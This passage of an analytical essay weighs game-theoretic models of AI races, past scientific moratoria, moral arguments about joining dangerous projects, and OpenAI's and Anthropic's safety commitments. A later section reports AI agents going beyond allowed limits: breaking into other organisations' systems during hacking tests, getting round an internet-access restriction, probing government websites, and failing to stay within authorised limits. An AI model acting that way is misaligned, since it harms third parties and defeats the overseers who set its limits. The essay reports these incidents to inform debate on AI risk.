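Whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company holds back depends on the size of the prize. The rivals' odds of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But each month of lead also shifts their odds by more, which gives them a reason to speed up. With three companies, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the ratio at exactly three, where such restraint has no effect on them.

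Gan's model leaves out the effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care about most. Its companies respond to payoffs and each picks one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down on condition that the others follow, and restraint can't build trust. For that reason, 27% may be too low. It may be too high in cases where the danger doesn't fall when one actor leaves. In the model, each company's project accounts for a third of the danger, nearly all of which disappears when the company almost stops. But a government that keeps its cooling aircraft on the ground doesn't make anyone else's aircraft less dangerous.

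Gan also thinks that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last. In his model of three racing companies, each company acting alone would accept a month's delay only if it added 33 times as much safety as the three would require if they decided together, so each would gain by breaking the pledge. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. Gan expects little slowing from it because it covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

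Restraint fares better in a model where rivals watch each other and can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their technology while a safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can strike only after the leading firm passes the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

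Let g be the speed of the threshold as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a single constant rate of disaster. The outcome depends on where λ falls:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
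- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the threshold, with the follower slightly behind. The leader can slow to the threshold's speed and let the follower catch up. If the follower then slows too, both are safe from then on. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and slowing was worth 0.3396 to it, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. A difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make a leader race if it expects the follower to race. The two cases differ only in what each firm expects of the other, so this is a worked example of the self-fulfilling prophecy that Carlsmith describes.

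The follower always uses the pause to catch up. Whether it then stops depends on how dangerous it would be to push past the threshold with a rival in pursuit. If λ is above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Greater danger therefore favors restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's model it widened the range in which countries raced to their own loss. The results differ because these firms can stay level and both keep waiting, which Tan's countries cannot do.

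The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has only two firms, they agree about the danger, and a disaster ruins both. The threshold also rises without either firm having to contribute. A leader already far beyond the threshold keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If secrecy keeps a firm from seeing its rival's progress until after a delay, the rival can cheat and build a lasting lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, but at high levels it can last however long the delay is.

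A follower that starts well behind may be more of a problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two unequal states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear losing control of the technology enough, both pause out of self-interest. In other cases, labelled "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears disaster and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing as people become more worried about AI.

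### Two cases where persuasion worked

Biologists have twice persuaded each other to hold back. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the method.

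In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They still ruled out the most hazardous ones. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium, although many disliked it.

The moratorium was fairly easy to follow, though. It lasted about seven months and covered a small part of a field that only a few laboratories had entered. Biologists competed hard, but for publications rather than military advantage. An academic who cheated would have gained little without publishing, which would have exposed the cheating. Commercial benefits were still some years off. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its human insulin won approval in the United States only in 1982. The moratorium also did not restrain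 secret state programmes. At about this time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a weapons programme with a civilian front, to exploit the new genetics.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop, but we don't know that the moratorium prevented any harm. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, and the US authorities began relaxing their rules within a few years.

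The more recent case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one and published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of them had earlier seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist in the group, says in ZME Science's *Scientists Call for a Global Pause on Creating "Mirror Life"* that such bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and cause lethal infections.

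According to *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the scientists opposed creating mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards against escape, unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would pose no extraordinary danger. They asked funders to say openly that they would not support such work, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

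Several institutions have since taken up the warning, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site kz24.news. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could spread in people or the environment, with potentially catastrophic results. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and an international conference met in Singapore on 28 September. The article also mentions doubts among British scientific advisers, who noted that a mirror bacterium's structure might help it evade immune systems but could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

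Holding back from mirror life requires little sacrifice at present. The scientists estimated in 2024 that the capability was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments, so nobody is giving up something they could have next year. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can pursue those without building an organism. The Straits Times reports that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer. The agreement will be harder to keep if a laboratory ever comes close to creating a mirror organism.

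In both cases there were few actors, the rivalry between them was fairly weak and the benefits of going ahead were distant. Most of the people who asked for restraint would have done the work themselves, and they asked for something narrow. In 1949, American scientists advised against building the hydrogen bomb, but their country faced a hostile rival and their government overruled them. Advanced AI involves intense rivalry and large, immediate rewards, so it looks more like the hydrogen bomb in these respects. Solar geoengineering is somewhere in between, because few states could carry it out but the relief from heat could come within months.

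Neither biological case included someone who had already decided to go ahead whatever the others did. The two cases support persuading people early, before anyone has a programme to defend, but they aren't evidence about what a government should do once persuasion has failed.

### The chemist and his replacement

Someone who thinks persuasion has failed may still refuse to take part. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the work will go on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another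 young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, will think it obvious that George should take the job. Williams doubted that this was right. He objected that utilitarianism makes us as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He also objected that it treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation, which he must drop whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Williams saw this as an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the commitments that make his actions his own.

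The argument is harder to apply to a government, which acts on behalf of other people. It is not clear that a government has an integrity to protect at their expense. Still, the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it doesn't depend on the agent being a person. If a careful government releases particles that disrupt the rains in another country, farmers there have a complaint against it that they wouldn't have if it had merely failed to stop someone else. Any programme also needs engineers and pilots, each of whom is in something like George's position.

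Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). People who use it sometimes mean that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that we have to count tiny shares of harm instead of treating them as zero.

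This doesn't help George, whose colleague argues instead that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover responds to that argument by looking at side effects. One person's refusal may encourage others to refuse, and one person's participation may make the work look respectable. He also considers a rule he takes from the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover is sympathetic to judging acts by their results, and he is wary of the rule because it can amount to caring more about one's own virtue than about the people who get hurt. Williams answered this kind of charge in a later essay on moral self-indulgence. He argued that a man who refuses because of what the weapons do to people is different from one who refuses because he likes to think of himself as someone who would refuse.

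The colleague also doesn't say where the keener chemist would go if George took the job, which is a practical gap in his argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the keener chemist would advance the weapons by 10 units a year and George by 6. George then prevents 4 units a year by taking the job if the other chemist leaves the field. If the other chemist finds another weapons job, the total is 16 units instead of 10. George therefore reduces the expected harm only if the chance of the other chemist finding such a job is below 40%.

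Defenders of stepping in can accept all this and still give what is often called the lesser-evil reply. They say that when every option is bad, a decent person picks the least bad, and that someone who could have reduced the harm but refused has let others suffer to keep his own conscience clear. They can grant that George would be doing something terrible. In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a leader can be right to do a wrong thing and still be guilty of it. On that view, George could be right to take the job and still have good reason to feel ashamed.

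The reply applies only if the worse result would have followed. Below the break-even probability, a government expects holding back to lead to the least harm, so its scruples should not leave people worse off. The moral case and the arithmetic conflict only above that point, and the size of the conflict depends on how much more harm the reckless version does than the careful one. Carlsmith's invented risks are 50% if one's own country builds the AI and 60% if a rival does. With those numbers, a government that is certain its rival will rush should still hold back if it counts harm it does itself as more than 1.2 times as bad as harm it fails to prevent. In the earlier cooling example, where the careful programme did 2 units of harm and the reckless one 10, it would have to count its own harm as more than five times as bad. Many people who put some weight on the distinction between doing harm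 and failing to prevent it could therefore refuse to join the AI race but agree to cool the planet.

Hannah Arendt raised a different worry in 1964, writing about officials who said they had kept their posts under the Nazis to prevent something worse. She observed that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." If she was right, a careful actor who joins in to limit harm may become less careful.

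### Predicting one's own conduct

"Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses this kind of case using the example of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. He is able to do this, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review.

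Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think the professor should decline, because what matters is what would actually happen if he accepted. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take. Both views have awkward consequences. If the professor follows the possibilist's advice, he accepts and never writes the review. The actualist lets him use his own laziness as an excuse, and has to say that he ought to accept and write the review but ought not to accept.

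A government that considers joining a dangerous project in order to make it safer is in the professor's position. If a rival is certain to go ahead, the best course may be to join and stay careful. But once it joins, the government will face competitors, sunk costs and officials whose careers depend on the programme. A possibilist would say that it should join and stay careful because it can, while an actualist would first ask whether it would in fact stay careful after joining.

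The forecast can matter a great deal. Take the same risks as before, 10% if nobody rushes, 60% if the rival does and 50% if the careful country steps in and stays careful. Suppose that the risk is 65% if it steps in and then drifts into carelessness, whatever its rival had planned. Joining is then better only if the chance of drifting is below a limit that depends on how sure the country is about its rival:

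| Confidence that the rival will go ahead | Risk of holding back | Joining is better if the chance of drifting is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 95% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | never better |

A country that is 90% sure of its rival, well above the simple break-even point, should therefore hold back if it thinks there is an even chance that it will grow careless.

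A possibilist would object that the country is treating its own future choices as if they were outside its control. This objection has some force for a single person who could simply resolve to do better, but much less for a government, because the people who decide to join are often not the people who will run the programme ten years later. Possibilists tell an agent to assume the best of its own later choices, but not of anyone else's. A minister who can't control her successors has to predict what they will do, whichever theory she holds. An engineer who joins a laboratory hoping to influence managers who can overrule him has to do the same.

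Douglas Portmore takes a position between the two in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He argues that a person should choose among the courses of action they can secure by what they intend now. The professor should accept if forming a firm enough plan today would ensure that he writes the review, and decline if no plan he could form today would hold. For a government, the equivalent of a firm plan is a commitment that would be hard to undo, such as a law that grounds the aircraft if doses exceed a fixed limit, or an outside inspector with the power to halt the work. If it can't set up such a commitment before it joins, it has little reason to count on the careful version of the programme.

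## The case for joining in to do it less badly

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both began with people who thought AI might prove disastrous and decided to build it anyway. Their argument resembles the one George the chemist heard from his colleague, but it claims more for taking the job:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not a careful developer takes part.
2. A careful developer at the front can do things an outsider can't, such as studying the most capable models, setting norms that rivals copy and telling regulators what is on the way.
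3. It will stay careful under competition.
4. The good it does outweighs the danger it adds by intensifying the race and by building the technology itself.

If all four are true, joining lowers the total harm.

OpenAI published its version of this argument in its 2018 Charter. It said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

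People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require work on large models. The company admitted that this is a difficult trade-off, since such research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

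It also said it might prefer progress to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected rather than the one it hoped for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, calls the strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the front than leave the front to others. The bet loses most of its appeal if the others would have waited or gone much more slowly.

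### Whether one more competitor adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winning team's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

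A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. When μ is 1, that point brings the least able team level with a fully careful team of the highest ability, but when μ is 5, it closes only a fifth of the gap.

Suppose none of n teams knows anyone's ability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them, so each has less reason to be careful.

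The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, they give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody's ability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | its own ability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| 1 | everyone's ability | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 5 | nobody's ability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
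| 5 | its own ability | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | everyone's ability | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

In most of these cases an extra team makes things worse. When every team's skill is known, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and that lead shrinks on average from a third of μ with two teams to a quarter with three. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

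This model doesn't directly test whether a careful newcomer would help, because every team in it is equally self-interested, but it does suggest how one might. In the row where μ is 1 and abilities are known, a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%. If its arrival also halved the enmity between all the teams, the risk would be 32%, lower than before it joined. So a newcomer that makes its rivals less afraid of losing to each other can reduce the overall risk despite adding competition, while one that makes them more hostile increases the risk in both ways. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist has the same logic, since keeping it would remove a team and might also reduce the fear of losing. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number.

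The effect of information complicates the second step of the argument. In the model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability. A developer that publishes what its AI systems can do, so that regulators can prepare, also shows its rivals how close the race is. But the model assumes that everyone is racing. William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI teams that studied how to control advanced AI, and later resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he wants racers to check constantly how close their competitors are, because they may find that there is no close race and that they can slow down. His advice is compatible with the model if the racers haven't yet established that they have a serious rival.

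### Catching up

A newcomer also changes how far apart the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at level 3 it can use the technology without danger. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, which is less than 1.

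In this model, a race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the race is close. In one of the paper's examples, the risk of disaster is 11% for a state deploying at the limit of its knowledge and 1% for a state deploying one level below it. Suppose an attempt with the basic technology has a 14% chance of ending the race, in either a win or a disaster. A laggard at level 1 that tries it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it had caught up to level 2, the same attempt would give it a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

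The laggard's gamble can be rational for a state that hates losing. If the laggard is otherwise certain to lose, the gamble is worth taking when 0.03e is greater than 0.11(1 − e), where e is how bad losing is relative to a disaster. This holds when e is above about 79%. The calculation is simplified, because in the full model the laggard might also catch up by waiting. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. When enmity is high and the basic technology works fairly well, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up.

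A company that joins a race to make it safer should therefore be careful about where it ends up, because the worst position may be just behind the leader, with investors and staff who can't bear to lose. That gives some support to OpenAI's view that it had to be at the front. But a company that starts from nothing has to pass through the position just behind the leader to get there, and when its competitors are not very hostile to each other, the world may be better off if it never closes the gap. The paper's three-country version doesn't settle the matter either, because the safest arrangement can be one leader, two leaders or a three-way tie, depending on how hostile the countries are to each other and on the state of the technology.

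There is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up 338 people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. But winners, and players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose it.

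Both preregistered hypotheses failed. People were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict what they chose. The result in the title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. For players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If both had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This second result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out what people chose in the first round. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the relation between being ahead and playing safe disappears or even reverses.

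So the better-supported finding is that people copied each other's recklessness. If companies behave similarly, a visibly careful developer could make its rivals a little more careful, as defenders of joining hope. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as cause and effect, and in their game a player's carelessness could not ruin the other players.

### What a developer at the front can do

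Safety research is the clearest benefit a careful developer can offer, because others can use it too. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. But if the research makes a rival's technology somewhat safer, the rival may use a more dangerous version than it would otherwise have dared.

Stafford and colleagues show how this could happen. In an example where losing is only 30% as bad as a disaster, the states hold back their most powerful versions when the risk of deploying one is above about 20%, and always deploy them when it is below about 17%. Calculations with the paper's numbers show that if researchers cut that risk from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. But when states already deploy their most powerful versions, every improvement in safety helps. AI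 companies already release very capable models, so the second case is probably closer to their situation, at least for products they think they can sell. The first could still apply to systems they currently consider too dangerous to release.

Researchers also don't have to own a frontier model to study one. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. But outsiders can do this only if a developer gives them access or the law requires it to. A company that wants to be open can show other developers that giving access is practical. Access to a finished model also doesn't let outsiders try a new training method at full scale.

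The effect of joining on norms is harder to assess. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied further development to safety measures that became stricter as models grew more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks over the following months. A defender of joining would predict this, though governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time.

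Critics of Anthropic say that its influence on regulation has been less helpful. In online debates among AI safety researchers, they point to its hesitant support for SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and to criticism of New York's RAISE Act by one of its founders, who warned that the act could expose smaller companies to heavy fines for technical violations. The act's sponsor replied that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing for training. Anthropic says that some definitions in the bill were too broad and that it would prefer one national rule. A company can sincerely want regulation and still object to a particular law, but its commercial interest makes its objections hard for others to judge.

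### Whether the careful developer stays careful

The Procrastinate problem, of someone who could do the careful thing but won't, is no longer hypothetical for these two companies.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop and assist as one of the arrangements that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to success. Saunders thought the promise seemed mostly unrealistic. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't repeat it, but he expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter's promise because it includes governments and doesn't depend on a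 rival being ahead. It is also vaguer, because he doesn't specify what would trigger such a period.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the removal to the 2024 version, which cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. A mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves, and the Charter still has a section on long-term safety.

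According to Saunders, the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous abilities, did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated a "Critical" risk. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. So people who had joined to make the work safer did change a rule. But the chief executive still made the main decision on whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the safety advisers. Saunders says many or all of those who had spoken up later left. He resigned too, and objected strongly to agreements under which departing employees could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew these agreements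 after they became public.

That commitment has since been tested. On 1 September 2026, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber-security, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This is nominally what the staff had asked for, but OpenAI still largely decides for itself whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

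Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In *Core views*, Anthropic then said it planned to commit, in ways outsiders could check, to developing models beyond certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy turned this plan into a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind.

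Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Published plans and risk reports are now central to the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for protecting models from theft, preventing misuse, making the models trustworthy and advocating industry-wide rules. The company hopes to reach these goals, whereas the old pledge was a condition for continuing.

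The change follows from the original bet. If rivals will go ahead anyway and are less careful, a pause by the careful company only gives them the lead, so a promise to pause regardless makes little sense. But the pledge was also the closest thing Anthropic had to a firm plan for staying careful. The new version also gives the least protection when the race is close. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals can see its progress takes the fewest precautions in a close race.

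A few months later, both companies did pause some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI later announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber-security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

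OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

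These pauses show that a company in a close race can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals to agree, although it loses something by doing so. But the pauses were short or partial, or had no announced end, and they came after something had gone wrong. They also show that careful developers have accidents too, which counts against joining. We don't know whether a less careful company in OpenAI's place would have paused for longer, for less time or not at all.

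On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

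Altman's pledge is probably the best evidence so far that a leading developer can set a norm, because he matched a specific commitment within days. But it is still only a promise about access. Anthropic's offer to slow down depends on the other developers, and the company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. A supporter would call this consistent, since Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown rather than a lone one. But joining has not visibly slowed the race yet.

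### Fifteen per cent against thirty

In online debates about Anthropic, one defender gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose someone at the company thinks the risk of human extinction is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI first and 30% if another company does. It isn't obviously wrong for that person to help build it. They could instead try to persuade governments to stop everyone from building AGI, but that might fail, and they might have more influence over governments from inside a leading company.

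The gain is much smaller than 15 points, because Anthropic might not come first. If it is one of four equally placed developers, joining lowers the risk by a quarter of 15, or 3.75 points. If the extra competition makes every developer's AI more dangerous by four points, joining does harm on balance. The defender can reply that Anthropic also reduces the risk from its rivals' systems, through research they can use and norms they adopt. Joining is then worthwhile if

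15w + b > a,

where w and a are, as before, the chance of coming first and the points of risk that competition adds, and b is the number of points by which Anthropic's example and research lower the risk. Much of the disagreement is about b and a, and nobody has measured either. Saunders would want a wide margin for error. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs wouldn't justify imposing a serious risk on other people, but that ten times might. With w at a quarter and b at zero, that would require a to be below about 0.4 points.

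Critics have also objected that the comparison stops at the first AGI. If Anthropic succeeds safely and another company builds its own AGI soon afterwards, the world has to survive both. With independent risks of 15% and 30%, the chance of disaster is 40.5%, which is higher than the 30% if Anthropic had stayed out. For joining to help in this case, Anthropic's success would have to reduce the later system's risk to below about 18%. The defender in that debate agreed that the benefit isn't simply the difference between the two numbers, but thought that the first AGI could have a large influence on how people use the technology and how governments regulate it. That is possible, but it would require the careful developer to do much more than reach AGI first.

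Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. They argue that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you may not try to kill him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work, and that building something that might kill everyone is likewise wrong even when others are doing it. Defenders instead compare the developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critics answer that the patient has agreed to the operation, while nobody has asked the rest of humanity. This seems a strong reply, but it counts against every developer, and it doesn't help someone decide what to do about the ones who will carry on. The defender quoted above accepts that a company would be reckless to continue if stopping would remove the whole danger, but he denies that Anthropic could remove it that way.

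Critics also say that a company which believes these numbers should tell the public plainly and ask governments to stop everyone, itself included. In *Core views*, Anthropic said something close to this for one case. If safety turned out to be practically impossible, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could prevent dangerous AI. It added that a world where safety was impossible might look reassuring until very powerful systems existed. Saunders would have every racer write down beforehand when it would stop and how. Without such a plan, a company might always find the evidence slightly too weak to act on.

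The first step, that AI was coming anyway, is the hardest to check because these companies helped bring it. Anthropic says that several of its founders worked out in 2019 how AI improves predictably with more computing power and data, and that the same team led the training of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. Critics think this work brought powerful AI forward by years. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), reports that Google's leaders refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. One critic guesses that advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. The critics' estimates are guesses about what would happen without these companies, and so is the defenders' belief that someone else would soon have had the same ideas.

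Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the closest thing to a test of this argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush that followed suggests that one company's restraint delayed it by a few months at most. But OpenAI had also joined the race in the name of safety, and ChatGPT grew out of work that Anthropic's founders had done there.

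## The case for stopping the others

When a careful developer joins a race, the other developers are still racing. If the careful developer or its government could stop them instead, nobody would act early, and the world would get the best outcome rather than the middle one.

The invented risks used earlier show why trying to stop the rival can be attractive. They were 10% if nobody rushes, 60% if the rival does and 50% if the careful country gets in first. Suppose an attempt to stop the rival works half the time and adds 10 points of risk, for instance from war, whether or not the rival had planned to rush. If the rival is certain to rush, the total risk is 45%, which is lower than for either joining the rush or holding back. Stopping also requires less confidence in the forecast, because it beats holding back once the chance that the rival will rush is above 40%, compared with 80% for joining.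 But if the attempt added 25 points instead of 10, it would never be worthwhile.

Delay makes both assumptions less likely to hold, because a rival can use the time to hide and protect its work and to acquire the means to hit back. People who favour force therefore tend to want it soon, before anyone can know what the rival would have done.

### A promise that would not hold

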